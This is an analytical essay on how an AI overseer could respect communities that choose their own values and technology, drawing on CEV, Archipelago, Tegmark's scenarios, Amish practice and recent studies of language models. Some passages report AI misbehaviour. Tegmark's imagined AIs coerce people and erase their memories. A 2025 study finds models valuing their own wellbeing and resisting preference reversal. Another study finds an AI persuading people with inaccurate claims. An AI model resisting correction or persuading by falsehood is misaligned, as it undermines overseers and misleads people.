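In the worked case, the overseer overrules 2,000 farmers who would keep the ban on medicine even if they knew every relevant fact. It also overrules 10,000 others who would agree with the overseer if they knew more but do not agree now. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because she would consent if she could, but if she is awake, he has to ask her and accept a refusal, even if he is sure she will regret it.

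Yudkowsky holds human helpers to the same standard. He says that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, and that a politician should not claim to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thinks an AI needs different precautions, because people are bad at predicting one another's wishes and too fond of interfering for other people's good. But a patient keeps her right to refuse surgery however well her surgeon can predict what she will regret.

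Yudkowsky also replies, more strongly, that CEV "has no moral authority" and nobody need change their opinions to match it. It would give humanity emergency first aid, and people would vote directly once they had grown wise enough. On this view, CEV would resemble an occupying army whose presence is justified but which nobody has a duty to obey. However, CEV's first decisions might last. Yudkowsky guessed that the procedure replacing CEV would contain a bill of rights, which might bind every later system even if people changed their minds.

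He also thought CEV would harm people by arguing with them or showing them its reasoning, because they should invent their own philosophies. This worry is reasonable, but hiding the reasoning would leave the farmers under a rule that somebody had justified by appeal to the farmers' own wishes, with no way to check whether that claim was true. It would also fail to meet Christiano's demand that people be able to see that their society treats them as equals.

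### Doing what is right or merely permissible

Idealised wishes may also be the wrong thing to consult. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that human preferences derive from people's values and reasons. The farmers want their children to live because they love them and think their lives matter. If those reasons are good, an AI could perhaps act on them directly, without predicting anybody's wishes.

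In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers asking the AI to work out what is morally right and do it. If it could not find any such truth, it would fall back on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) or shut down. In *Superintelligence 24* (2015), Katja Grace notes that this avoids some of CEV's complications, but also that CEV would already lead the AI to look for objective morality if people care about it.

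The right action might be terrible for us. Suppose an action is right only if no other action would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might then convert the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Everyone would probably die, because human brains are an inefficient way to produce pleasure.

Bostrom therefore considers a weaker instruction, to do whatever CEV prefers among the morally permissible actions. If morality permits people to keep most of their money when they could give it all to charity, this instruction would leave humanity much more freedom than an order to do what is best. But it would not help if the theory about pleasure were true, because under that theory only the best action is permissible.

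Bostrom would prefer to keep the Milky Way for humans and other animals and give the remaining hundred billion or so galaxies to hedonium. He thinks this still gives morality great weight, because it sacrifices only a small fraction of the total. Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, objects that the choice affects only the Milky Way, so what happens elsewhere is irrelevant. Keeping the Milky Way from hedonium might mean choosing 10²⁴ thriving beings over 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. He compares the appeal to fractions with excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. He admits, however, that he shares Bostrom's preference.

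Anyone certain that the theory is true will find Häggström's argument hard to answer. The preserve makes more sense as a compromise between theories for people who are unsure which is true. It gives up roughly a hundred-billionth of what the theory about pleasure requires, and saves nearly everything that matters to us under most other theories.

### A parliament of moral theories

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), Newberry and Ord develop an idea Bostrom first suggested in 2006 for finding such compromises. A person unsure which moral theory is true imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is. The delegates bargain and then vote.

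In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing dinner. She gives a 40 percent chance to the view that only human welfare counts, 30 percent to a view that also counts pigs but not clams, 10 percent to one that counts all animals, and 20 percent to one that bans pork. She would enjoy pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. She would eat the pie if she followed her most likely theory, and the linguine if she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, since it has a 50 percent chance. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably settle on the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

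To encourage compromise, they let the imaginary delegates believe that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Even the largest party then has a reason to bargain with the smallest. In fact, the option with the most votes wins.

Newberry and Ord designed the parliament for one person's uncertainty, but communities could use it too. Suppose the three communities must set one age for leaving home, and have delegates in proportion to population. The city has 80 percent and wants twelve, the farmers have 12 percent and want sixteen, and the town has 8 percent and wants eighteen. The city would win every ordinary vote, but in a lottery weighted by delegates it would face a 20 percent risk that its children would have to wait until sixteen or eighteen. All three might then prefer to let each community set its own age within agreed limits, so bargaining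 could lead them to something like the two-layer arrangement without anyone designing it.

The trick with the lottery would not work on real delegates, who would discover it. Once the city knew that the option with the most votes always won, it would stop bargaining. An honest lottery would keep the incentive to bargain, but would occasionally impose the wishes of 8 percent on everybody. Losing a vote may also hurt a real person, such as a girl who has to stay in the town, in a way that it cannot hurt a moral theory.

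A parliament's decisions can also be inconsistent. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three options. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the parliament votes on two options at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide which option wins. An overseer that set the agenda would have that power even without a vote.

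### Blended volition

Goertzel and Pitt would have people do most of the work of choosing the values. Their "coherent blended volition" combines the essential parts of conflicting views into a new whole, and everyone whose view goes into the blend has to agree that it keeps enough of what matters to them. They distinguish this from averaging, which would set the age for leaving home at fifteen, between the town's age and the city's, and might satisfy neither. If the town cares mostly about family life and the city about education, a blend might let a girl of thirteen attend a city school during the week while living at home.

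People with opposing views would produce such blends by exploring possible futures together in detail. Goertzel and Pitt borrowed the method from *Solving Tough Problems* (2004), which describes its use in helping to end apartheid peacefully. They hoped internet technology could extend it to the whole world, perhaps with an AI moderating the discussions. They thought such tools would be much easier to build than an AI able to extrapolate volitions, and that people should define their own values in any case.

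Blending answers the objection about consent better than its rivals do, because people actually agree to the result. But it takes time and effort, and some people will refuse to take part. The farmers, who have no computers, would have to send letters or delegates. Someone would still have to decide what happens if the town agrees to nothing, or if its elders agree but its young women do not. A skilled AI moderator could also influence the outcome considerably by choosing which scenarios people discuss. Goertzel and Pitt suggest using profiles of people's beliefs for routine decisions and consulting the people themselves on contentious ones, which would save time but bring back some of the guessing they disliked in CEV.

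### An overseer that believes it has found the moral truth

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes or wants. If they are right, a superintelligence might discover moral truths that people have missed, just as it might discover new physics. An essay from Forethought about handing decisions to AIs discusses the worry that these truths would be alien to us, and therefore bad by current human values. In Häggström's extreme example, only the balance of pleasure over suffering matters, and every life contains more suffering than pleasure. The best possible world would then have nobody in it, and an AI that discovered this would try to kill everyone.

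Moral realism does not by itself entitle an overseer to impose the moral truths it discovers, because a truth about how people should live doesn't settle what anyone may do to those who live otherwise. The overseer might discover that the town's religion is false and also that nobody may force people to abandon a false religion. Learning more about morality would then make it interfere less.

But the overseer might also correctly conclude that it may impose some rule. Imposing the rule would then be permissible, and anyone who thinks that superior knowledge can never justify ruling others would be wrong about that case. Defenders of self-government cannot exclude this possibility just by pointing out that expertise and authority are different. They can reply that nobody else could distinguish this overseer from one that was lying or mistaken. That is a good reason not to build an AI that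 acts on such conclusions alone, but a weaker argument against an AI that really does know it may impose the rule.

Moral anti-realists deny that there are objective moral truths. On their view, an overseer that claims to have found one is probably expressing values that came from its builders or its training. It therefore cannot justify imposing those values by appealing to moral truth. But anti-realism does not require tolerance either, because "nobody should impose values on others" is no more objectively true than the overseer's values. An anti-realist who hates domination can still oppose the overseer wholeheartedly.

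Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes a view between these two. In this view, when people ask what is right, they are asking what they would decide, by their present way of making decisions, if they knew more and thought better. Moral questions then have true answers, but the answers depend on human minds. If the town and the city would still reach different answers under those conditions, there may be no single moral truth for an overseer to impose on both.

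*Morality as Fixed Computation* explains why the starting point has to stay fixed. People do not think a future is good merely because its inhabitants want what they have. If they did, they would welcome an AI that changed them to want something easy to provide. If an overseer made the townspeople long for city life and then gave it to them, their satisfaction would not justify what it had done.

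If strong value pluralism is true, an overseer that claims to have a complete ranking of values is mistaken. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a superintelligence would not eliminate value pluralism as an imperfection, because intelligence needs several values to stay adaptable in an unpredictable world. This is a claim about how minds work, and it could be true even if only one of those values were real. Still, it gives builders a reason to be suspicious if their AI ends up caring about a single thing.

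Pluralism does not show that the overseer must leave people alone just because their values are as real as the values they conflict with. If life on the farms and life in the city are both good and neither is better, farmers whom the overseer forces into the city may not end up with worse lives. The objection to forcing them has to be that it matters whether people choose their own way of life, and pluralists must weigh that value against the others. They could reasonably let the overseer give a dying child penicillin and forbid it to close the farms, and still disagree about the eleven-year-old who wants to leave.

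## Communities that choose their own technology level: proposals from 2014 to 2024

A ban on all technology later than 1900 affects a community's habits, how long its members live and how much they can find out about other communities. *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), by Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, sets out rules for a world that permits such bans. Later writers put an AI in charge of similar worlds.

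### Alexander's Archipelago

Alexander starts from a problem for liberals. A government that may punish only violence and theft has to allow tobacco billboards, even if they persuade more people to smoke and some of those people die of cancer. But if it may also act against indirect harms, people who dislike gay marriage or religious schools will claim that these do indirect harm too, and each group will again try to ban what it dislikes. Alexander proposes that people who agree about which indirect harms matter move to the same community.

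He imagines a wizard who reveals an unsettled archipelago and gives a free ship to any group large enough to support itself there. Groups usually write a charter that sets out their ideals and form of government, which may be anything from an absolute monarchy to a direct democracy, and invite only people who agree with it. One community might ban slurs, and a community of dieters might ban open boxes of doughnuts at work.

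The wizard then organizes a central government called UniGov. The communities contribute to an army, which UniGov uses against any community that invades another or seriously harms it from a distance, for instance through carbon emissions. UniGov also keeps out unwanted information and goods, so nobody may bring televisions into a community that has given up modern technology. This protects a low technology level much better than a ban on attacks would, because bringing in televisions is not an attack.

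UniGov's most important job is to look after children. Anyone who wants to leave a community can go to a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket out, and UniGov will destroy a city that tries to stop them. Since a child may not know this, or may feel too guilty to go, UniGov also enforces strict laws on child-rearing and requires every child to take a class about the other communities. The class's list starts with UniGov's own capital, which admits anyone, so everyone who leaves has somewhere to go.

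The class conflicts with the protection against unwanted information. A community may otherwise decide exactly how much contact it has with the outside world, but a UniGov teacher will describe that world to all its children. The farmers could keep out aeroplanes, but their children would still learn that aeroplanes exist. Alexander admits he has no perfect solution.

He also worries that new parents might move to a community with high taxes and excellent schools, then return to their old community once their children have grown up. UniGov might charge them extra tax after they leave. He suggests UniGov could keep the money, so that a woman who fled an oppressive town would not have to subsidize it.

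Like Nozick, Alexander expects the freedom to leave to help people who stay. Factory owners who lose workers to a nearby factory will probably let the rest form a union. But he doubts that people would leave often enough for this to work well. Americans can move between fifty states with different taxes and gun laws, but few do so for political reasons, because they have homes, friends and jobs where they are. He concludes that Archipelago is not a practical solution to real problems, although he thinks moving some way towards it is worthwhile, for example by letting a conservative Christian law school set its own rules.

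### Who would control UniGov

Archipelago can make particular political questions clearer even though it depends on a wizard and free land. Some critics complain that these assumptions mean nothing follows from it for a crowded world without wizards, but no model matches the world in every respect. People can ask whether letting a province secede would bring a country closer to Archipelago without expecting anyone to give them land.

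A related complaint is that every quarrel would lead someone to found a new community, until most communities had only one or two members. Alexander's remarks about how rarely Americans move suggest that people would be more likely to stay where they are.

The most important criticism concerns UniGov itself. Alexander does not explain who works for it, who commands its army, who writes the compulsory class, or how the communities that pay its taxes could change its policies. The best answer is that UniGov depends on the communities for taxes and soldiers. If it began to favour some communities, the others could stop paying, and soldiers who grew up in a conservative Christian town might refuse to burn it down. A large group of communities could probably restrain UniGov in this way, though one small town could not. An AI in the same role might need neither taxes nor soldiers, in which case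 the communities would lose even this limited check.

### An AI in the central role

Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) describes twelve possible futures with advanced AI, of which the "benevolent dictator" is the closest to the two-layer arrangement. In this scenario, a single superintelligence openly runs the world and aims to make people flourish. It has divided the Earth into sectors, including one for learning, one for parties, several for different religions and a traditional one where people grow their own food. Universal rules forbid harming others, making weapons and trying to build a rival superintelligence, and each sector may add its own rules. The AI teaches all children that they are free to move between sectors, and it watches everyone through a bracelet that can also sedate or kill the wearer.

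In Tegmark's world, someone who breaks a local rule can choose between the local punishment and permanent banishment from the sector. In his example, two women fall in love in a sector that punishes homosexuality with prison. They can go to prison, or leave and never see their old friends again unless the friends leave too. Archipelago's UniGov would also help them leave, but the community would run the prison. In Tegmark's world, the AI has to carry out every punishment, because a human who punished another human would break the rule against harm. An overseer that enforces communities' rules therefore shares responsibility for all of those rules, including the ones it would never have chosen.

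Letting offenders choose banishment over local punishment also weakens local law. A treasurer who has spent his sector's savings on himself could choose exile and keep what he bought, unless the AI counts embezzlement as harm under the universal rules. The AI could do so, and could treat fraud and broken promises the same way, but the sectors would then no longer decide for themselves how to handle those offences.

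In Archipelago, people found the communities and write the charters, whereas Tegmark's AI designs the sectors and people choose among them. Some residents of Tegmark's sectors would like humans to have more say in shaping their society, but they keep quiet because challenging the AI would be suicidal. Others are outraged by what happens in other sectors and afraid that their children will move there. Meaningness, a site sympathetic to Archipelago, identifies the same attitude as Archipelago's main ideological obstacle and calls it universalism, the idea that meanings must be the same for everyone, everywhere. An overseer could easily stop universalists from attacking their neighbours, but they would still believe it was wrong to leave their neighbours alone.

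Two of Tegmark's other AIs interfere less. The "gatekeeper" only prevents people from creating another superintelligence, as unobtrusively as it can, perhaps by erasing researchers' memories of their progress. It would let the farmers live as they liked but wouldn't stop the city from wiping them out. The "protector god" secretly improves people's lives while preserving their feeling of being in control. It allows some preventable suffering because too many lucky escapes would reveal its existence.

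The gatekeeper and the dictator both limit technology, since neither will tolerate a rival superintelligence. The farmers would never notice this limit, but the city, which wants to try every enhancement of the mind, might eventually reach it. An overseer that claims to let every community choose its technology level would therefore treat the two unequally.

Tegmark also describes a "libertarian utopia" with no overseer, in which many superintelligences agree to respect property. Some zones have no advanced machines because groups of landowners there have banned selling land to non-humans. He doubts that these zones would last, because the AIs could buy them up without breaking any rules. The AIs could persuade people to campaign for land sales, and even a determined opponent of technology might sell a field to save a sick child's life.

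### Borders between technology levels

Hanson's *Utopias Garden World and Wall* (2020) divides a utopia into garden, wall and world, and a land sale of this kind is a problem with the wall. Hanson imagines a small human quarter in a huge alien city on a distant planet. The city keeps the peace fairly well, but the humans cannot support themselves and have to trade with aliens they do not understand. Hanson thinks people in a utopia should treat most outsiders like these aliens, without assuming that they share the utopia's values. It is hard to give general advice about the garden, because each community lives differently, but he thinks very different communities might want similar walls.

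Hanson suggests paying for results. The farmers can't judge a doctor from the city, but they could agree to pay her only if the patient is well within a month. They could buy weather forecasts or a bridge on similar terms. This works best when the results come quickly and are easy to see. It would be much less useful for a brain implant whose side effects appear after twenty years, and it doesn't address the problem of a patient who comes home wanting to live in the city.

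Another proposal would assign each technology level its own sphere of territory and influence. It is based on how modern societies mostly leave the Amish and uncontacted tribes alone. After superintelligence arrives, people who kept the technology of the 2020s would be in a position like that of the Amish today. AIs and uploaded minds would get more than 99 percent of the territory that humanity eventually settles, because they can withstand faster space travel and reproduce more quickly. People with significant brain enhancements might live in space colonies or new desert cities, and superintelligences would not run countries whose people lack such enhancements. The Earth refuge in Yudkowsky's Sysop scenario was an early version of this idea.

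The plan would be hard to start, because the first person with a brain implant cannot form a city alone. It also cannot satisfy people who want to control what happens in other spheres, such as those who think nobody should settle Mars. One compromise would let doubtful practices continue where they already exist but not spread. For example, factory farming might remain on Earth but never reach other planets, though this would serve farmers better than the animals.

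Moving up a level would be fairly easy. A man who has lived with the technology of 2020 might decide at seventy to go to the Moon for rejuvenation rather than die of old age. Moving down would be harder, partly because people cannot easily give up what they have gained. A woman from the city might have her brain implant removed before joining the farmers, but they might still refuse to admit her because she would know how to build things they had decided to live without. People would also have more pressing reasons to move up than down, since many will die without better medicine and hardly anyone will die for lack of older technology.

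The people in a sphere might also want to make their own discoveries. A superintelligence would then not tell them how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, or even whether a proof exists. Tegmark's knowledge sector is similar, in that a person can ask the AI to lead them close to an insight and leave them the joy of finding it. But each person there makes that choice individually, while a sphere's culture makes it for everybody, including a young mathematician who would rather know the answer now. She could move up to a sphere that has the answer, but her old neighbours might not let her return, because she could reveal it. Withholding discoveries therefore makes moves between spheres even harder to reverse.

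The case for withholding a discovery also depends on who suffers without it. A proof can be withheld for centuries without hurting anyone, but if a sphere wants to find its own cure for cancer, patients will die in the meantime, including children who don't care who discovers it.

### How the Amish choose

The Amish are the best real example of people who choose their own technology level, and they do use some modern technology. *Amish Community Not Anti-Technology, Just More Thoughtful*, from the Illinois broadcaster WILL, describes an Amish man in Pennsylvania who checks his voicemail about four times a day and has a propane-powered forklift in his shop. In The MIT Press Reader's *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, a researcher who spent three years in Amish communities concludes that the Amish care far more about what adopting a device would mean for the community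 than about how it works.

The Amish worry about cars because families who have them tend to go off in different directions. *You hold the whole world in your hand* (2015) quotes one publication's warning that free use of the car "will certainly lead us where we don't want to go". A family may hire a driver but not own a car. Elizabethtown College, which has a research centre on the Amish, reports that most groups forbid electricity from public lines. Batteries are easier to control, whereas a house with a socket in every room can run any appliance, whether or not anyone has thought about it.

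Each church district has its own regulations, the *Ordnung*, which are usually unwritten. Elizabethtown College's *Regulations* explains that church leaders update them as new issues arise, usually with input from members, and that members discuss controversial items such as mobile phones and computers at their meetings. Each congregation affirms its regulations twice a year, before communion. Districts generally have only 20 to 40 households, and Amish America's *Do Amish use technology?* says they disagree a good deal about which technologies are necessary.

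A ban on everything invented after 1900 is crude by comparison. If the farmers in the three-communities example asked how penicillin would affect their community, they might well allow it, since it does not scatter families or bring in foreign entertainment. The sick child is in danger partly because her community chose a cutoff date instead of considering each invention. An overseer could try to help her without overruling anybody by first asking the farmers to consider penicillin separately.

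### Who stays, who leaves and who joins

According to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026*, about 421,200 Amish people live in North America, and on average 85 percent or more of Amish children join the church as young adults. Members vow at baptism to obey the *Ordnung*, and *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* reports that those who leave afterwards are shunned, which cuts them off from church and family. Leaving before baptism therefore has much milder consequences than leaving after it.

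Differences between Amish groups make it less clear that high retention shows young people are happy with the rules. MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups*, which reposts part of a news report, gives a leaving rate below 6 percent for children from more traditional families and about half for those from the most progressive ones. If people left mainly to get better technology, the strictest groups should lose the most. Donald Kraybill, a leading scholar of the Amish, explains that strict groups tend to live in more secluded places and that the outside world can seem distant and intimidating to them. Children from progressive families already live much like neighbouring groups that permit cars, so leaving is a smaller change for them.

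A farm of 1900 would differ far more from a city of enhanced minds than the Amish do from their neighbours. Kraybill's explanation suggests that few children might leave the farm even if many were unhappy there. An overseer therefore could not judge from the number who left whether the children had a real choice.

Very few people move in the other direction. The demographer Cory Anderson told Penn State that only 154 outsiders had joined the Amish over the past 70 or 80 years, although the Amish don't turn people away. According to Amish America's *Study*, he and Stephanie Thiehoff searched 71 church directories, covering about 90 percent of the Amish in North America, for non-Amish surnames, and asked two knowledgeable converts to help find any they had missed. They left out converts from closely related religious groups. Many of the converts later left.

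The 154 converts were 0.146 percent of the baptized members alive in 2010, which implies about 105,000 members. If 85 percent of Amish children join, that membership corresponds to roughly 18,600 people who grew up Amish and did not join, or about 120 for every convert. The comparison is rough, but it fits the prediction that moving down is rarer than moving up.

Converts also have to learn a new way of life and usually a new language, so technology is not the only obstacle. Twenty-four of the 154 converts joined a small network of churches in Maine that hold services in English. A low-technology community that wanted newcomers could probably attract more by making it easier to fit in.

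One-way movement would slowly empty a community with small families. If 15 percent of each generation leaves, nobody joins and couples have two surviving children on average, 12,000 farmers will dwindle to about 2,400 after ten generations. The Amish avoid this by having five or more children per family, so their population doubles about every 20 years. But at that rate, 12,000 farmers would become 384,000 after a century and need much more land. Tegmark's dictator limits births, and some of its subjects resent this. An overseer that fixed a community's borders and limited its births might cause it to disappear, even without interfering in anything else.

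### The child with a curable infection

Suppose the farmers' sick child is six years old. If the overseer never interferes in communities, she will probably die. UniGov's free ticket would be little use to her, because a feverish six-year-old cannot decide to move away. Her parents could take her to the city for a week's supply of penicillin, but they would lose their home if the community did not let them return.

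A better arrangement could follow the Amish practice of using some things without owning them. The farmers could keep the drug out of their valley but let parents take sick children to a hospital in the city. The community would give up very little, and every child whose parents agreed and could get there in time would be saved.

Some parents would still refuse, so the overseer might guarantee every child a minimum of medical care. It would then have to decide how much to include. Suppose the farms have 300 births a year, and 50 children a year die before eighteen.

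| What the overseer provides | Child deaths a year | What this involves |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | Nothing |
| Antibiotics for children who would otherwise die | 35 | About 40 visits a year |
| Vaccines as well | 12 | About 300 more visits a year |
| Every treatment it has | 1 | Constant monitoring of every child |

The argument for antibiotics, that children will die without them, applies equally to vaccines and monitoring. If the minimum includes whatever would save a life, it will rise with the overseer's medical knowledge until the farmers have the same medicine as the city. The overseer could instead weigh the lives saved against the intrusion. Antibiotics save a child for every two or three visits and vaccines one for every 13, while monitoring saves 11 more children a year but requires watching every child all the time. A reasonable farmer might accept the antibiotics and vaccines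 but refuse the monitoring, in which case 11 children a year would die whom the overseer could have saved.

Another possibility is to let parents decide everything until their daughter is eighteen and then let her choose where to live. This seems to interfere least, but she has to survive to eighteen to choose, so the right to choose already requires access to penicillin. It also suggests where the required minimum could stop, since she needs a working mind and a reasonably healthy body to choose, but not a perfect memory or a lifespan of 200 years.

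Some choices cannot wait until she is eighteen. Suppose the city has a treatment that doubles a person's lifespan but works only before the age of ten. Without it, she can never have the long life the city offers. With it, she could still become a farmer, but she would probably outlive her children. Neither decision leaves both lives fully open to her. The same was true of the schooling in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, and a city that kept inventing treatments for young children would create many more such cases.

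Penicillin is an easier case. It cures the infection and leaves her as free to be a farmer as before, so her future gives no reason to withhold it. A single dose from a visiting nurse also changes very little on the farms, though the farmers could still say that the drug threatens their community. A reasonable base rule would guarantee children the treatments they need to reach adulthood and be able to choose, provided in whatever way disturbs the community least. This rule would not settle the question of the lifespan treatment.

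### Protection the farmers did not choose

Even if the overseer gave the farmers no medicine, they would not face the risks of 1900. The residents of Tegmark's traditional sector live off the land "as in yesteryear", but without worrying about famine or disease. The overseer in the three-communities example does less, but it would stop any army at the valley's edge and would probably stop a plague before it arrived, if only to protect the neighbours.

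Suppose that a real society of 1900 had a 2 percent chance each year of an invasion, epidemic or famine that killed a tenth of its people. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one such disaster would be about 45 percent. If the overseer quietly prevents all such disasters in a farming community that has chosen the technology of 1900, the overseer is choosing the community's level of risk. The farmers may then come to think that steam engines and telegraphs are enough to keep people safe.

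Something similar is already true of the Amish. Anderson puts their average life expectancy at 81.2 years, a few years above that of other Americans, whereas an American born in 1900 could expect to live about 47 years. The Amish live in a country that fights epidemics on everyone's behalf. According to EBSCO's *Amish Culture*, some communities in Pennsylvania worked with state health agencies during the COVID-19 pandemic. It also says that the Amish are exempt from military conscription, although the army defends them like everyone else.

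A low-technology community's way of life is still genuine when outside help is available, just as a climber who can call a rescue helicopter is still climbing. Tegmark worries that many people with no real challenges would eventually find their pleasant lives meaningless, but the Amish seem to get much of their sense of purpose from belonging to a community, which does not depend on danger. They are an imperfect test because they still face real risks, such as losing a farm by neglecting the fields.

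The dependence does weaken the farmers' case against penicillin. They cannot easily argue that any later technology would destroy their way of life when later technology already guards their valley. They could answer that they never asked for protection and cannot refuse it. That is a fair answer to the claim that they owe the overseer obedience in return, but it does not show that a course of penicillin would do any damage.

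It also means a vote to keep the ban may be badly informed, because the farmers would be comparing the city with a version of 1900 that never existed. The overseer could correct this by publishing a yearly list of the disasters it had prevented, with an estimate of how many people each would have killed. The farmers could then decide whether they still preferred their own tools. A protector god could not publish such a list without revealing itself, so people living under one could never find out how much of their safety they owed to it.

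Long protection might also destroy the farmers' ability to protect themselves. Real farming societies stored grain and isolated the sick because they had to. After a century without famine or plague, the farmers might see stored grain as waste and forget how to run a quarantine. If the overseer then failed or left, they would be in more danger than their ancestors were in 1900. The city could replace some of the lost protection with its own technology, so dismissing the overseer would be much more dangerous for the farmers than for the city.

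They could reduce this danger by keeping their granary full, practising quarantine every few years, and asking the overseer to step in only when their own efforts failed. This would take time and grain, and a few people might die if help came late. But they would understand the risks of their way of life much better, and they would have a better chance of surviving without the overseer if they ever voted to dismiss it.

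## What current AI systems show about imposed values and community-set rules

An overseer that enforced only its base rules could still change how the farmers and the townspeople live if its own values affected its advice to them. Nobody can test this on a superintelligence, but hundreds of millions of people now talk to large language models, which companies train on huge amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language. Researchers have begun to measure which values these models express, how far they can change people's minds, and whether communities can set the rules the models follow.

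### Preferences that nobody intended

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The list included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers swapped the order of the options to cancel out any bias towards the first, then looked for scores that would explain each model's choices.

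The researchers assumed that the value a model places on an outcome varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². The chance that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If *x* has an average of 1, *y* has an average of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 percent of the time. If no values of μ and σ² fit the model's choices well, the model has no consistent preferences.

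The scores fitted larger models better. A model's preferences are circular if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would make a quarter of all triples circular, but for the largest models the share was below 1 percent.

Mazeika and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life and ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also gave lower scores to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed. An overseer with that trait might resist human correction, although the study did not find that present models actively do so.

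The trade of ten lives for one may reflect the model's insensitivity to the number of lives as much as a lower value placed on Americans. For each country, the researchers fitted the score for saving *N* lives as *a* ln(*N*) + *b*. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is *e* raised to the power (difference in *b*)/*a*. A model that barely distinguishes a hundred lives from a thousand has a very small *a*, so even a slight preference between nationalities produces an enormous exchange rate.

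The exchange rates also depend on what the model is doing. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated the experiment with five models and 50 outcomes, but had the models make some of the choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings were similar across settings, with an average agreement of 0.96 on a scale where 1 means identical. But about 61 percent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, and for the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across settings was 2.47 times the smallest. When writing a school essay, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur, but it did so for none of them in the news, Reddit and neutral settings.

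A company could therefore test an overseer's values in one setting and be unpleasantly surprised by its behavior in another. Trhlik and colleagues did not determine whether the setting changes a model's preferences or only its prediction of what the user wants to read.

A model can also rank outcomes consistently without trying harder to achieve the ones it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, told seven models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other writing won a competition. The model ranked some of these outcomes highly and others low. Judges who could not see the prize preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to write better, since work done after a plain instruction to try hard won 77 percent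 of comparisons with work done without one. A person who cared deeply about saving lives in one country would probably try harder if winning would fund that.

Preferences seem to matter more when a model can choose its own work. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models pairs of tasks and had them start the one they chose. All 20 tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. The size of the effect implies that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven. The models also preferred well-written questions and slightly disliked culturally specific ones. The exact effect sizes are uncertain because the models themselves labelled the questions and agreed only moderately on the labels.

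These preferences matter little in a chatbot that has to answer whatever people ask, but they could matter a lot in an overseer that decides which of ten thousand petitions to read first. If a city's lawyers sent clear, general complaints and a farmer sent a badly spelled letter about a local custom, the overseer might read the city's complaints first, even though nobody had told it to favour the city.

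### Values in ordinary conversations

Forced choices are artificial, so researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, studied real conversations. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) started with 700,000 anonymized Claude conversations from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended more on judgement than on fact, and had Claude models label the values each answer expressed.

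Claude expressed 3,307 different values in the conversations studied. The most common were helpfulness (in 23 percent of the conversations), professionalism (23 percent) and transparency (17 percent). Claude supported the user's values in about 43 percent of the conversations, reframed them in 7 percent and resisted them in 5 percent. Strong resistance mostly occurred when people wanted something harmful, such as hacking techniques. When Claude was supportive, it expressed the same value as the user about a fifth of the time.

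An assistant like this would help the farmer to farm and the city's engineer to build, without asking either to justify a way of life. Its less obvious influence comes from how it reframes requests and what it chooses to mention. In relationship advice, Claude brought up "healthy boundaries" far more often than elsewhere. Suppose a young woman in the religious town asks how to be a more obedient daughter, and the assistant gently suggests that she set some boundaries with her parents. Many people would call this good advice, but it assumes a view of the family that her elders reject. If every young woman in the town received it for twenty years, the town might change a great deal without anyone breaking a rule.

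Huang and colleagues could not measure such long-term effects. They also used Claude to judge Claude, which may have inflated the amount of helpfulness they found, though human reviewers accepted nearly all of the labels that they checked. Claude's users could also leave the conversation, so its politeness to them does not show how it would treat people who could not leave.

### Changing minds without force

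Ramsahoye's worry about gradual, unnoticed changes in values depends partly on how persuasive AI is. The best evidence on this comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations.

In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

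In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching, with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it and the coached debaters were equally persuasive. Across all the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their minds, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. People could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

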